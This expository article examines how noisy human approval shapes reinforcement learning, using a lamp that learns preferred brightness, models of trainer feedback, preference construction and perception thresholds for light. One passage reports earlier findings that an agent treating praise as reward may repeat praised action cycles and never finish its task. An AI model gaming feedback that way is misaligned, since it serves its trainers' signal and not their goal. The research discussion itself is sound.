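# Noisy Human Feedback in Reinforcement Learning: Why People Approve Near-Optimal Actions and How the Limits of Perception Affect Learning

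## Training an agent by approval and disapproval

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error how to act. Usually a programmer writes a rule that scores what happens, and the agent adjusts its behaviour to maximise its total score. For many tasks nobody can write that rule, often because the right behaviour depends on one person's taste. Researchers have therefore built agents that learn from a person who watches them and marks their actions good or bad. People sometimes approve an action when a better one was available, and how well the agent learns depends on when they do this.

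In *Learning Behaviors with Uncertain Human Feedback*, He, Chen and An (2020) set up a remotely controlled bulb that learns how bright one person wants the room. The bulb chooses among ten light levels, from 0% to 99% of its maximum in steps of 11 percentage points. The person sits in the room with a web page that has buttons for good, bad and no feedback.

The *state* is the agent's situation, which here is whether the person is reading, watching videos or talking with others. An *action* is something the agent can do in that state, and the lamp has ten actions. A *policy* is a rule that assigns an action to every state, such as 66% for reading, 22% for videos and 44% for talking. A *reward* is a number the agent receives after acting. In standard reinforcement learning, the best policy is the one that collects the most reward over time, with later rewards usually counting for less than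 immediate ones.

The lamp's task is simpler than most because the lamp's action doesn't affect which state comes next. Whatever level the lamp chooses, the person goes on reading. In a board game, each move changes the position for the next one, so a good move may pay off only much later. Researchers call a task like the lamp's a contextual bandit. The agent observes the state, acts and gets an immediate response, and the next state doesn't depend on what it did. A mark on an action therefore concerns that action alone, which makes it easier to study what people mean by their marks.

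The *trainer* is the person who judges the agent's actions, also called the *user* when the agent is learning that person's own tastes. The *utility* of a light level is how good it is for the user, who may be unable to put a number on it. The user's *favourite action* in a given state is the level with the highest utility, and the *gap* between two levels is the difference in their utility. If 66% is the favourite for reading and 55% is almost as pleasant, then 55% is a *near-optimal action*, and the user's choice of button when the lamp settles on it matters a good deal.

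### Approval, reward and comparison

Pressing a button gives the lamp *evaluative feedback*, a judgement of an action it has already taken. The simplest way to use such feedback is to turn it into a reward, +1 for good and −1 for bad, and run an ordinary learning algorithm on the result. This has worked in some applications, but it ignores a difference in meaning between feedback and reward.

In *Policy Shaping* (2013), Griffith, Subramanian and colleagues tested their methods on a small version of Pac-Man. The game gave 500 points for eating all the food while avoiding the ghost and 10 for each pellet, and it subtracted a point as time passed and 500 for a loss. The agent can add these numbers up and trade one against another, and the best policy is by definition the one that scores the most points.

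When a trainer presses "good", MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues (2017), in *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*, treat this as a comment on the agent's behaviour, roughly "that was good". If the agent treats it as a reward to maximise, it may keep repeating a cycle of actions that earns praise and never finish the task. Earlier studies had recorded this failure.

MacGlashan and colleagues also made a robot unlearn a behavior by praising it. They used TAMER, an algorithm that treats each piece of feedback as a sample of a numeric reward. They first taught the robot to stay still when it saw a pink ball, using many rapid button presses that added up to a large reward. Then they taught it to drive forward when it saw only a cylinder. With both objects in view, the robot stayed still, as they wanted. They pressed the button once to encourage it to keep still, and it drove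 forward. The single press was smaller than the earlier total, so it lowered TAMER's estimate of the value of staying still below its estimate for driving forward.

Griffith and colleagues avoid the problem by treating each mark as a label with no magnitude, a judgment of whether the action was the right one. The agent uses these labels to infer which policy the trainer has in mind. The dispute over near-optimal actions arises here because this approach requires an assumption about which actions people label as right.

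*Comparison feedback* is a judgement of which of two options is better. A user might see the room at 55% and then at 66%, and say which level is better for reading. *A POMDP Formulation of Preference Elicitation Problems* (Boutilier, 2002) uses a more elaborate comparison called the standard gamble. The system asks whether the user prefers a guaranteed outcome to a lottery that gives the best possible outcome with probability *l* and the worst with probability 1 − *l*. Boutilier scales utility from 0 for the worst outcome to 1 for the best, so a correct "yes" means the guaranteed outcome has a utility of at least *l*.

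When users compare two options they see both, but when they approve or disapprove of a single action they have to supply their own standard. When the lamp shines at 55%, the user may have to decide whether that is good before ever seeing 66%, the only better level.

### The all-or-nothing assumption

A learner that treats approvals as labels needs a model of how people give them. The model that He and colleagues set out to replace appeared in 2014 in *A Strategy-Aware Technique for Learning Behaviors from Discrete Human Feedback*, where Loftin, MacGlashan and colleagues presented two algorithms based on it. *Learning behaviors via human-delivered discrete feedback* (Loftin, Peng and colleagues, 2015) gave a longer account with more user studies.

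The trainer has a target policy in mind, with one correct action for each state. After the agent acts, the trainer compares the action with the target policy and misjudges it with a small, fixed probability. Whether the action looked correct or incorrect, the trainer may stay silent; otherwise, the trainer approves if it looked correct and disapproves if it looked incorrect.

If the correct lamp level for reading is 66%, the slip rate is 10% and the user always responds, then under the model the user approves 66% nine times out of ten. The user approves 55% and total darkness one time out of ten each, because the model treats all wrong actions as equally wrong.

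Both papers mainly study trainers' silence. In two of their online studies, Loftin and colleagues sorted 227 training sessions by when the trainer gave explicit feedback. In 125 sessions, the trainer responded to more than half of the correct actions and fewer than half of the incorrect ones. In 93, the trainer responded to most actions of both kinds. Six sessions showed the opposite bias, towards punishment, and in three the trainer seldom responded at all. For the largest group, silence usually meant that the action was wrong. One of the two algorithms uses a trainer's record to infer what that trainer's silences mean. In this model, a suboptimal action draws either an explicit "bad" or silence, unless the trainer makes a mistake.

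He and colleagues describe the model as one in which people give positive feedback only when the agent chooses the optimal action. This is a fair summary, but it leaves out slips. They do include a slip rate of 0.1 when they run one of the older algorithms as a baseline. Both sides accept that people sometimes approve a suboptimal action, but they disagree about whether the probability of approval depends on which suboptimal action it is.

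Loftin and colleagues deliberately left the relative utility of actions out of their model. The model represents how likely each action is to be the correct one, but not degrees of correctness. The researchers doubted that the strength or number of a trainer's signals would reveal relative utility, since a burst of presses might express frustration or an opinion of the agent's overall performance.

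The task also suited the assumption. Their trainers taught a cartoon dog to chase rats out of a field. A rat could enter at three points along each of the four edges, which made twelve possible observations, and the dog could run up, down, left or right. The dog chased the rat away if it ran to the edge the rat was coming from. Otherwise, the rat got in. When a rat comes from the left, no other direction is nearly right. Praising the dog for running up is a plain mistake, and there is no obvious reason why it should be more common than praising the dog for running down.

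Griffith and colleagues had used a similar model, in which the human knows the right answer and noise enters between what the human intends and what the agent observes. A single number *C*, the same for all actions, gives the proportion of labels that agree with the optimal policy. They also assume that the human has only one optimal action in mind for each state. Some states in their games had several, so they took 10 points off the game's reward for all but one. A programmer can break ties this way in a game, but the lamp's designer has no similar way to make a user care more about the difference between 55% and 66%.

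The assumption has a strong effect on what a learner concludes from a few marks. Looking only at an action's own labels, Griffith and colleagues put the probability that the action is optimal at

*C*^Δ / (*C*^Δ + (1 − *C*)^Δ),

where Δ is the number of "right" labels minus the number of "wrong" ones. If *C* is 0.8, three more "right" labels than "wrong" raise the probability to about 98%. That is sound reasoning if people approve suboptimal actions one time in five. If a user approves 55% almost as readily as 66%, the same three presses leave the learner nearly certain of a wrong answer, and further presses make it more certain still.

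### The argument from limited perception

He and colleagues assume instead that approval becomes gradually less likely as an action gets further from the favourite. The following steps explain why they expect this of the lamp's users.

1. People cannot readily consult their own utility functions.
2. Their senses are imprecise.
3. Neighbouring options, such as two adjacent light levels, often differ only slightly.
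4. So people are likely to approve some suboptimal actions, especially those close to the favourite.

All of this comes from one sentence in the description of the lighting experiment. The paper's section on the mathematics of the feedback model contains no further defence of the premises.

Either limit could produce a mistaken approval without the other. A user with perfect eyesight but no access to their own utilities can see that 55% is dimmer than 66% and still not know which is better for reading, while a user who knows that 66% is ideal but has imprecise eyesight may mistake 55% for it. The two limits also need different remedies. Showing the current light level on the user's screen, as He and colleagues did, helps with imprecise eyesight but not with a lack of access to one's own utilities.

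The third premise makes the errors depend on the gap. Anyone who wants to read will notice that the lamp is off. If the argument is right, mistaken approvals are frequent when the gap is small and rare when it is large. This is *gap-dependent noise*, whereas the older model assumes a constant error rate. The argument fits awkwardly with the experiment, in which He and colleagues chose ten light levels as a compromise. With more levels, people would struggle to tell neighbouring ones apart, and with fewer, the lamp might miss a comfortable setting. It is therefore unclear how hard neighbouring levels were to tell apart in the set-up that the argument describes.

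He et al. cite two earlier works for the two limits, and neither is about approving a learner's actions. Boutilier remarks in his introduction that utility functions are "very difficult for users to assess", but He et al. write "access". The difference matters because assessing a utility function means putting numbers on it, which may be hard even for someone who knows perfectly well which light they like best. Boutilier's model also gives less support than the citation suggests. He assumes that each user has a true utility function that never changes, and that users answer each type of question wrongly at a fixed rate, however close the options are. That fixed error rate is closer to the older assumption than to the new one.

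*The Bayesian brain* (Knill and Pouget, 2004), a neuroscience article on how the brain represents and uses uncertainty in perception and action, supports the claim that sensory information is uncertain. It also reports growing evidence that human perception comes close to the best possible use of that information, so it does not justify treating people as careless observers. The argument also depends on a separate question, how small a difference in brightness people can detect.

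He and colleagues also attribute mistaken approval to random outcomes. In Texas hold'em poker, a poor play sometimes wins a large pot, and a trainer who sees the win may well approve the play. Luck can mislead even a trainer without weak senses or hidden preferences, though it should matter less for one who has watched many hands and judges by the average. Chance also affects the paper's other experiment, with a virtual dog. The rat runs to one of six points along an edge according to fixed probabilities, so a dog at the best point can miss it while a dog at the next point would have caught it. The lamp is the better test of the argument from perception because a light level of 55% is the same every time.

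People may also approve an action that they know is second best. MacGlashan and colleagues found that trainers tended to approve a step on a needlessly long route when the dog had previously done worse, and to disapprove the same step when it had done as well or better. The trainers had seen examples of good and bad routes beforehand, so poor perception is an unlikely explanation, and they seem to have been rewarding improvement.

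People could thus approve suboptimal actions even if one of the first three steps were false. The fourth step also does not follow from the first three, because a user who cannot tell whether 55% is the best level might press "no feedback" instead of "good". Which of these steps hold, and what does a learner end up doing if its trainer approves the near-optimal actions along with the best one?

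## Whether people can consult their own preferences

The claim that people cannot readily consult their own utility functions can mean at least three things. A user of the lamp may have a fixed utility for every light level but find it hard to report. The utility may be fixed while the user's impression of it varies from one occasion to the next. Or the user may have no settled view of the 55% light level until someone asks, and may then form one partly from available cues, such as the level the lamp showed a moment earlier.

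These readings lead to different predictions about what happens when someone repeats a question or changes its context.

| Reading | Same question again | Same question in another context |
|---|---|---|
| Utility is hard to report | Same choice, though the person struggles to give numbers | Same choice |
| Utility is read with random error | Answers vary, mostly when the options are close | Answers vary around the same average |
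| Preference is partly constructed | Answers may be steady if the context is | The average moves in a predictable direction |

If utilities are merely hard to report, mistaken approvals don't follow, because the lamp's buttons require no numbers.

Random error does lead to mistakes, and to more of them when the gap is small. Suppose that the user's impression of each level is its true utility plus an independent error, drawn from a normal distribution with standard deviation *s*. The probability that the worse of two levels seems better is then

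Φ(−*g* / (*s*√2)),

where *g* is the gap and Φ(*x*) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below *x*. If utilities run from 0 to 1 and *s* is 0.1, a gap of 0.02 gives an error rate of 44%, and a gap of 0.3 gives one below 2%. This is the gap-dependent noise that He and colleagues need for their argument.

If people construct their preferences from the context, the result is *systematic error*, which is in the same direction each time and doesn't average out over repeated judgements.

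### What Boutilier claims

Boutilier, whom He and colleagues cite for this premise, was writing about software that makes decisions for people in settings from online shopping to clinical care. Boutilier says such software should choose its questions carefully because utilities are hard to assess. As support for that difficulty, he cites two textbooks, Simon French's *Decision Theory* (1986) and Keeney and Raiffa's *Decisions with Multiple Objectives* (1976). His own tests are computer simulations without human subjects.

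His model represents the difficulty mainly as a penalty for each question, partly reflecting the mental effort of answering it. The program weighs this penalty against how much an answer might improve the decision. In one test the penalty is 0.08, on a scale where the best outcome is worth 1.

Boutilier fixes the rate of wrong answers at 3% in his tests. If a program starts with even odds that a user's utility for an outcome lies above a certain point, one "yes" raises the probability to 97%. A second "yes" to the same question raises it to 99.9% if errors in the two answers are independent. If the same bias affected both answers, the second would add much less.

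Boutilier's paper supports the claim that utilities are hard to report, but only by citing textbooks. It assumes random error without testing for it. It also does not support the idea that people construct their preferences, since Boutilier leaves utilities that change over time for later work.

At one point He and colleagues interpret the claim more narrowly, to mean that people cannot accurately identify their preferred light level without comparing it with others. This narrower claim is plausible and easier to test than one about utility functions, but Boutilier's simulations provide no evidence for or against it.

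### Asking the same question again

Economists have mostly used lotteries to study whether people choose consistently, because the chances and prizes are easy to vary. Hey and Orme (1994), in *Investigating Generalizations of Expected Utility Theory Using Experimental Data*, asked subjects to choose from each of the same 100 pairs of lotteries on two occasions. They used the answers to compare expected utility theory, in which people weight the utility of each prize by its probability, with several more general theories.

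A design like this can show that someone switched answers, but it can't easily show why. The person may have forgotten the first answer or been in a different mood on the second occasion.

Agranov and Ortoleva (2017), in *Stochastic Choice and Preferences for Randomization*, ruled out much of this. They repeated some questions far apart, as earlier experimenters had done, and others several times in a row, after telling subjects that the questions would repeat. A large majority of subjects gave differing answers in both conditions. Their later overview, *Revealed Preferences for Randomization* (2022), put the share who switched on consecutive repetitions at 71%. People who switched in one condition also tended to switch in the other.

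Forgetting can hardly explain why someone gives a new answer to a question they have just answered. Agranov and Ortoleva's 2015 working paper lists three kinds of explanation: fluctuating tastes, mistakes, and deliberate randomization, perhaps to hedge or to avoid regret. The subjects were told that questions would be repeated, which makes deliberate randomization more credible because they knew they were contradicting themselves.

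Deliberate switching is weak evidence that people cannot consult their preferences, because someone who hedges between two lotteries may know that they are torn. Qiu, Li and colleagues (2024) point out that switching can be conscious or unconscious, and only unconscious switching is consistent with a user who misreads a fixed utility.

In *Beyond Noise*, Manghi, Di Cagno and Coricelli (2025) confirmed that people keep switching. They found that switching was related to conflicts between salient features of the lotteries, such as the probabilities of extreme outcomes, and was not explained by task difficulty or cognitive load. A lamp user could face a similar conflict if a setting of 66% made the page clearer but 55% was easier on tired eyes.

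Some switching may not be a mistake, since a person who likes two lotteries equally can pick one today and the other tomorrow without contradiction. Dohmen and Gerasimou (2025), in *Learning to Maximize Ordinal and Expected Utility, and the Indifference Hypothesis*, examined whether people learn to choose more consistently or whether indifference accounts for their behaviour. They showed 308 people 15 menus of two to four lotteries, each menu five times, and gave no feedback. Subjects could put off choosing, at a cost. If a lamp user is indifferent between 55% and 66%, both approvals are correct and nothing is lost if the lamp learns either setting.

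John Hey's *Does Repetition Improve Consistency?* (2001) reports that some subjects became more consistent with repetition but others did not. A learning algorithm that uses one error rate for all its users, or for one user throughout training, may therefore be inaccurate for many of them.

These experiments show that switching is common when people choose between lotteries, but the 71% figure doesn't apply to lamps. People have to weigh prizes against chances to judge a lottery, whereas they can judge a light level by looking at it.

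### How the range of a dial changes the preferred light

The psychologists Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic studied preference reversals, and their work did much to establish the idea that people construct preferences as they answer. When offered a likely small prize or an unlikely large one, many people choose the likely prize but put a higher price on the unlikely one. The opposite reversal is much rarer, although random error alone should produce both about equally often.

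Lighting research offers evidence closer to the lamp example. Researchers often study how much light people want in an office by asking them to set a dimmer to the level they prefer. *Using adjustment to define preferred illuminances* (Fotios, Logadóttir and colleagues, 2012) reports experiments in which the dimmer's range changed from trial to trial without the participants' knowledge. In Sheffield, 21 people set the light in a scale model of a desktop. In Copenhagen, 36 other people did the same in a full-size room without daylight. The table gives the results in lux, the unit for the amount of light falling on a surface. Office standards typically specify about 500 lux.

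| Experiment | Range of the dial (lux) | Mean preferred level (lux) | Position of the mean within the range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sheffield | 48–1,037 | 591 | 55% |
| Sheffield | 83–1,950 | 902 | 44% |
| Sheffield | 165–2,550 | 1,011 | 35% |
| Copenhagen | 21–482 | 337 | 69% |
| Copenhagen | 38–906 | 523 | 56% |
| Copenhagen | 72–1,307 | 645 | 46% |

Random error doesn't explain these results. If each person had one ideal level and hit it imprecisely, some settings would be too high and others too low, and the mean would stay about the same on every dial. In Sheffield, the same 21 people's mean setting was 71% higher on the dial with the brightest range than on the dial with the dimmest. More trials would have made each dial's mean more precise, but the three means would still have differed.

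There is little sign that the dials' upper limits kept people from reaching a fixed preference, which is another way the mean could rise. Someone whose ideal is 1,500 lux, for example, has to settle for 1,037 on the first Sheffield dial. If this happened often, many settings would be at the top of the lowest range. In Copenhagen, Fotios and colleagues found only a slight excess there, which they traced to trials that followed a brighter range. Otherwise, people used all parts of the dial about equally often.

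An earlier experiment by Scholz and colleagues, which Fotios and colleagues describe, is even harder to reconcile with a fixed preference. Fifty anaesthetists adjusted lamps until they could best see the larynx of a manikin. They settled at about 1,100 lux with two lamps that could exceed 2,500 lux, but at about 182 lux with a lamp that reached only 327 lux. If they had needed 1,100 lux to see well, they should have turned the weak lamp all the way up.

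However, the dial's range only partly determined people's settings. In Sheffield, the maximum rose about 2.5-fold from the first dial to the third, but the mean setting rose only 1.7-fold. If people had always turned the dial to the same point, their settings would have followed the maximum more closely. People seem to have some preference of their own, which they adapt to the available range.

People also settled on a higher light level when a trial began with a bright light than when it began with a dim one. If the same holds for the lamp, a user's opinion of 55% may depend on whether the lamp has just come down from 99% or up from 0%.

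Part of the Copenhagen experiment resembles evaluative feedback more closely, because people judged a light level that they couldn't adjust. After each of three sessions, the experimenters showed each participant that person's mean setting on the dimmest dial and asked whether they were satisfied or would prefer more or less light. People wanted more light in 52.8% of the answers, were satisfied in 39.8%, and wanted less in 7.4%. All but two of the 36 participants could have set a higher mean themselves. Half of the participants knew that the level came from their own settings, but this made no significant difference.

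The answers depended on which dial people had just used. After the dimmest one, 38.9% wanted more light, compared with 58.3% and 61.1% after the two brighter ones. A person might therefore rate the same lamp level "bad" after a run of bright levels and "good" after a run of dim ones.

Such a shift wouldn't make many people approve of reading in total darkness. Mistaken approvals would still cluster near the favourite, as He and colleagues expect, but mostly on one side of it. A learner that gathered a lot of feedback in the same context would become more certain of a favourite that partly depends on that context. This is a problem for any model that gives each state a single favourite action and ignores what the user has just seen.

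### Users who are still learning what they like

A user may also lack a settled preference because they haven't tried the options. Someone with a new lamp may have to read at 77% brightness for a while before they know whether that is too much.

The *assistive bandit* is a mathematical model of this situation. In an ordinary multi-armed bandit problem, an agent repeatedly chooses among options whose average rewards it doesn't know, like a gambler facing a row of slot machines. In the assistive version, a person suggests an option and the agent chooses which one to take. The person then experiences the reward, but the agent sees only the suggestions.

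If the person already knows their tastes and only makes random mistakes, the agent only needs to carry out whichever option the person has suggested most often. As long as the person suggests the best option more often than any other, the agent's expected total loss stays bounded however long it runs.

The same rule can fail when the person is still learning what they like. Suppose a user knows how good 55% is but has never tried 66%, which is better. They try 66% on an evening when they have a headache, dislike it, and ask for 55% from then on. The agent counts the suggestions and settles on 55%. More suggestions don't correct the mistake, because each one repeats it.

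The agent can avoid this by trying every option less and less often but never stopping. The user then gets more experience of 66%, so the headache counts for less. In the long run the agent's average loss falls to zero, provided the user most often suggests the option that has served them best so far.

*Learning from a Learning User for Optimal Recommendations* deals with a similar problem in recommender systems. In each round the system offers two items, and the user picks one based on their current estimate of their own tastes. The estimate is reliable only for items that resemble those the user has tried. A user with a poor estimate may reject the best item, learn nothing about it and reject it again. The paper concludes that random noise is the wrong model for such errors, because they depend on what the system has recommended before.

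The paper also shows how a user's slow learning holds the system back. The measure is regret, the total utility lost because the system offered something other than the best item. Over *T* rounds, the algorithm in the paper keeps regret to the order of

*d*²*T*^(1/2 + γ),

leaving out logarithmic factors. Here *d* is the number of features that describe an item. The number γ lies between 0 and 1/2, and it is larger when the user learns more slowly or experiments more.

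Dividing by *T* gives an upper limit on the average loss per round, in a model where utility is a weighted sum of an item's features. Ignoring constants and *d*, the limit after 10,000 rounds is about 0.01 if γ is close to 0 and 0.1 if γ is 1/4. The limit approaches 1 as γ approaches 1/2, where it no longer falls with time. The paper's experiments use synthetic data, so they provide no evidence of how fast real people learn their tastes.

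In both models, the user has a true utility and gradually discovers it through experience. In the lighting experiments, however, after using a brighter dial, people were less satisfied with a light level they had chosen themselves, so experience can also change the standard they judge by.

### Familiar options

However, people seem to judge familiar things quite consistently. Someone who has used the same desk lamp for years probably sets it without much thought and leaves it that way.

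In *Shared control in office lighting systems*, Lashina (2022) found some evidence that people's preferences persist from day to day. Her five-month study of a working office compared a lighting system that kept the last level a user had set with one that returned to a default overnight. People made fewer adjustments when the system kept their last level, and the resulting light reflected their individual preferences better. If they had formed new preferences each morning, the previous day's setting should have been no better a starting point than the default.

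The evidence is limited because several people shared each set of controls and tended to avoid changes that might cause conflict, so they may have put up with light they didn't like. But this reluctance alone doesn't explain the difference, since it would also have discouraged them from changing the default.

Consistency doesn't prove that people have a preference independent of context. An office usually has one set of lamps with one range, so whatever effect that range has on people's judgements stays the same every day. Similarly, Fotios and colleagues expect people in real rooms to be more satisfied than many of their participants, because people in real rooms won't have just experienced a brighter range. Familiarity with a task doesn't guarantee such a preference either. The anaesthetists presumably knew what they needed to see, but they still chose far less light from the weaker lamp.

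This may not matter much for a lamp that stays in one room. The lamp needs to learn what the user likes in that room with that bulb, so a preference formed there is the right one to learn. It matters more during training, because the lamp may run through levels that the user would never have chosen, and each level becomes part of the context for judging the next. A brighter bulb brings the problem back, because the 66% setting then gives more light and the user has to get used to a new range.

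## How finely people can tell options apart

A user with settled tastes may still approve a light level other than their favourite because they can't see the difference. He and colleagues base this part of their argument on the remark that "human sense is inaccurate", but how much this explains depends on the size of the inaccuracy. If people missed 30% changes in brightness, it could explain most cases where they approve 55% when their favourite is 66%, but it would explain little if they noticed every 2% change. He and colleagues didn't test whether their 40 participants could tell neighbouring levels apart, but psychologists and lighting researchers have measured similar limits.

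### The just noticeable difference

Suppose someone sees two lamps and has to say which is brighter. If the lamps are almost identical, the person will be right about half the time by guessing. If one is twice as bright as the other, the person will almost always be right. Between these extremes, the share of right answers rises smoothly with the size of the difference, along a curve called the *psychometric function*. The curve has no point where a difference suddenly becomes visible, so researchers define the *just noticeable difference* as the difference at which people reach a chosen rate of right answers, such as 75%. People still do better than chance with smaller differences and still make mistakes with somewhat larger ones.

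The measured limit also depends on how researchers ask. In a forced-choice experiment, people must choose an option even when they see no difference. In other experiments, people report a change when they notice one, and a cautious person may wait until they are sure. Two people with equally good eyesight can then appear to have different limits.

In the nineteenth century, Ernst Weber proposed that the just noticeable difference grows in proportion to the starting intensity. Elliott and Hu (2026), in *The detectability of vertical illuminance differences to optimize energy use*, write Weber's law for light as

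Δ*L* / *L* = *k*,

where *L* is the luminance of a surface (the light reflecting from it), Δ*L* is the smallest noticeable change and *k* is a constant, the Weber fraction. On a matt surface, luminance rises in step with the light falling on it, so the same fraction applies to measurements in lux. If *k* is 0.1, a person needs a change of 10 lux to notice a difference at 100 lux, and a change of 50 lux at 500 lux.

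Gustav Fechner built on this by treating each just noticeable difference as one equal step of sensation. On this assumption, perceived brightness rises with the logarithm of light intensity, so going from 100 to 200 lux looks like the same change as going from 200 to 400.

Both laws are approximations. Elliott and Hu cite findings that Weber's law is useful at moderate intensities but fails at very high and very low ones. The fraction also varies with the stimulus's size, duration and position in the field of view, and with the light level the eyes have adapted to, so no single number describes how well people see differences in brightness.

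### Why comparisons go wrong

Knill and Pouget give several reasons in *The Bayesian brain* why the senses provide uncertain information. The eye turns a three-dimensional scene into a flat image, which loses some information. Neurons add random variation to the signal at an early stage. The sense organs also have structural limits, such as the number of receptors in the retina. Random variation matters most for the lamp, because it makes the same page under the same light look slightly different each time.

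The psychologist Louis Thurstone turned this idea into a model of comparison in the 1920s. Like the model of misread utilities, it assumes independent normal errors of standard deviation *s*, but here the errors arise in the senses. Suppose option A is better than option B by a gap *g*, and the person picks whichever gives the stronger impression.

They pick A correctly unless the error in B exceeds the error in A by more than *g*. The difference between two independent errors also follows a normal distribution with mean 0. Its variance is *s*² + *s*² = 2*s*², so its standard deviation is √2·*s*. The probability of picking the better option is therefore

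Φ(*g* / (√2·*s*)),

which is 1 minus the earlier error rate for misread utilities.

With a gap of 0.25*s*, the person picks the better option about 57% of the time, which is hard to tell from guessing. They pick it 76% of the time with a gap of 1*s* and 98% with a gap of 3*s*. The just noticeable difference, the gap at which they pick the better option 75% of the time, is about 0.95*s*. A *near-tie* is a pair of options whose gap is too small for people to rank them reliably.

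Looking again helps if the errors are independent. Averaging *n* impressions of each option divides the standard deviation by √*n*, so 16 looks at each would raise the 57% to 76%, and 144 would raise it to 98%. Looking again wouldn't remove a systematic error, such as the effect of having just used a brighter dial.

The lamp's user has a harder task because they must compare the light with a standard they remember or imagine. If that standard has an error with standard deviation *m*, the probability of a right answer becomes Φ(*g* / √(*s*² + *m*²)), so a poor memory for light can cause as many mistakes as poor eyesight. When *m* is twice *s* and the gap is 1*s*, the user is right only 67% of the time instead of 76%.

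### Luce's cups of coffee

Economists usually assume that indifference is transitive, so that a person who is indifferent between A and B, and between B and C, is also indifferent between A and C. Luce (1956), in *Semiorders and a Theory of Utility Discrimination*, objected that this requires people to detect even the smallest difference in utility.

Suzuki (2010), in *Prolegomena to Threshold Utility Maximiser's Preference Logic*, quotes Luce's example of someone who prefers coffee with one cube of sugar to coffee with five. An experimenter prepares 401 cups. The first contains one cube, and each later cup contains a hundredth of a cube more than the one before, so the last contains five. The person can't taste the difference between neighbouring cups and is indifferent between them. If indifference were transitive, they would also be indifferent between the first cup and the last, but they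 prefer the first.

Luce's solution was to let a person prefer *x* to *y* only when the gap exceeds a threshold δ:

*u*(*x*) > *u*(*y*) + δ.

Preferences that follow this rule form a *semiorder*. Suppose a reader's utilities are 1 for the 66% light level, 0.97 for 55% and 0.93 for 44%, and δ is 0.05. The reader is indifferent between 66% and 55%, and between 55% and 44%, but prefers 66% to 44%.

Suzuki notes that Luce offered the semiorder as a non-statistical counterpart of the just noticeable difference. In Luce's model, a gap smaller than δ never affects a choice, whereas in Thurstone's model even a tiny gap has a slight effect. If a hundredth of a cube of sugar makes a gap of 0.01*s*, a person in Thurstone's model picks the better of two neighbouring cups 50.3% of the time and the better of the two end cups 99.8% of the time. An experimenter would need about 250,000 comparisons between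 two neighbouring cups to show reliably that the person wasn't guessing.

In both models, a learner gains little by asking people to compare neighbouring options directly. But in Luce's model, the learner can rank two neighbours by comparing each with a third option. The reader in the example prefers 66% to 44% but has no preference between 55% and 44%, which is possible only if 66% has a higher utility than 55%. This inference depends on a sharp threshold, and with random error the learner would have to repeat the questions.

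### Detecting changes in light

Much of the research on noticing changes in room light comes from efforts to save electricity. When demand threatens to exceed supply, a building can dim its lights, and its managers want to know how far they can dim them before anyone notices. Newsham, Donnelly and colleagues reviewed the experiments up to the mid-2000s in *The Effect of Ramps in Temperature and Electric Light Level*.

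In one of them, Kryszczuk and Boyce (2002) asked 16 people to watch a black target on a white background while the light on it faded. The light started at either 1,090 or 475 lux and took between about 3 seconds and 2 minutes to fade. On average, people reported a change when the light had fallen by about 20%, or roughly 220 lux from the higher level and 95 lux from the lower one, as Weber's law would predict. Neither the speed of the fade nor doing subtraction at the same time made a difference.

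Shikakura, Morikawa and Nakamura (2003) found a lower figure with 55 people in a simulated office. They started with 750 lux on the desk and changed it to between about 560 and 1,000 lux, either at once or over up to 16 seconds. People who weren't working didn't notice changes of up to about 8% in either direction. People doing office tasks didn't notice falls of up to 16% or rises of up to 22%, both of which Newsham and colleagues round to 20%.

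The two experiments gave different results on attention, possibly because mental arithmetic leaves the eyes free to watch a target and office work does not. But Akashi, Neches and Bierman (2003) had some of their 24 participants do word puzzles on paper or on a screen, and the type of task had little effect. Their participants noticed when the light had fallen by 15% to 20% from 500 lux. Attention probably matters in some conditions, but the size of its effect is uncertain.

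The lamp's user often has to compare the present light level with one they saw several steps earlier, and Akashi and colleagues (2004) studied that kind of comparison. As Elliott and Hu describe it, participants looked at a scene lit to 500 lux. The researchers then blocked their view for 3 or 100 seconds, changed the light, and asked whether it was now higher, lower or the same. People could detect a 20% fall after 3 seconds but needed a 30% fall after 100 seconds.

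Gradual changes may be harder to notice than sudden ones, though the evidence for this is also mixed. Chraibi and colleagues (2019) found that at least 80% of people will not notice a change in light that takes longer than 4.86 seconds. This presumably applies only to changes of about the size they tested, since people would notice a room going dark. Newsham and colleagues conclude that drops in light of more than 20% can go unnoticed when the light changes by 1 lux per second or less. But their evidence comes from experiments that recorded when people turned the light back up, and some may have noticed the change earlier without minding it.

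Elliott and Hu used forced choice, which removes the effect of caution. Eighty people sat in front of a white wall 10 metres long, divided into five panels. Four panels received 75 lux, and the fifth received 5%, 10%, 15% or 20% less. After a second of darkness, the panels lit up and a computerised voice asked which was dimmest. Each participant saw every combination of panel and difference ten times. The researchers varied where participants sat and looked.

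People did best with the panels near the middle of the wall and worst with those at the ends, even when they sat directly in front of an end panel and looked at it. Elliott and Hu had expected people to do worse with panels further away. They conclude that designers can dim unoccupied areas by at least 10%, and corners by up to 25%, without anyone noticing. The corner figure goes beyond their data, since the largest difference they tested was 20%.

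"Without anyone noticing" is also too strong for changes near the threshold, because people at the threshold still see the difference about half the time. Elliott and Hu set the threshold at 60% correct, halfway between perfect performance and the 20% expected from guessing among five panels. Someone who sees the difference on half the trials and guesses on the rest will score 60%.

Their set-up differs from the lamp's in ways that could matter. Participants were looking for a difference and saw all the panels at once, while the lamp's user sees one level at a time and may be busy reading. The wall was also much dimmer than a typical desk, and the room had no other lighting.

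### What the limits mean for the lamp

The lamp's ten levels are 11 percentage points apart, but under Weber's law they don't look equally far apart. Going from 11% to 22% doubles the light, while going from 88% to 99% adds only an eighth. The next table uses Thurstone's model to estimate how often a user would correctly say which of two neighbouring levels is brighter. It assumes that the light is proportional to the setting, that the room has no other light, and that users' errors are the same size at every level on a logarithmic scale. The last three columns assume that users judge correctly 75% of the time when the just noticeable difference is 10%, 20% or 30%, which roughly spans the measured limits.

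| Levels | Extra light at the higher level | If the limit is 10% | If the limit is 20% | If the limit is 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 11% and 22% | 100% | over 99.9% | 99% | 96% |
| 33% and 44% | 33% | 98% | 86% | 77% |
| 55% and 66% | 20% | 90% | 75% | 68% |
| 88% and 99% | 12.5% | 80% | 67% | 62% |

These are illustrations, since the experiments didn't all measure detection at the 75% rate. They suggest that the premise holds well for bright levels and poorly for dim ones. A user who likes 88% brightness for reading could easily mistake 99% for it, particularly after a minute or two at other levels. A user who likes 22% for videos would rarely confuse it with 11%, so if they approve of both, eyesight is unlikely to be the reason.

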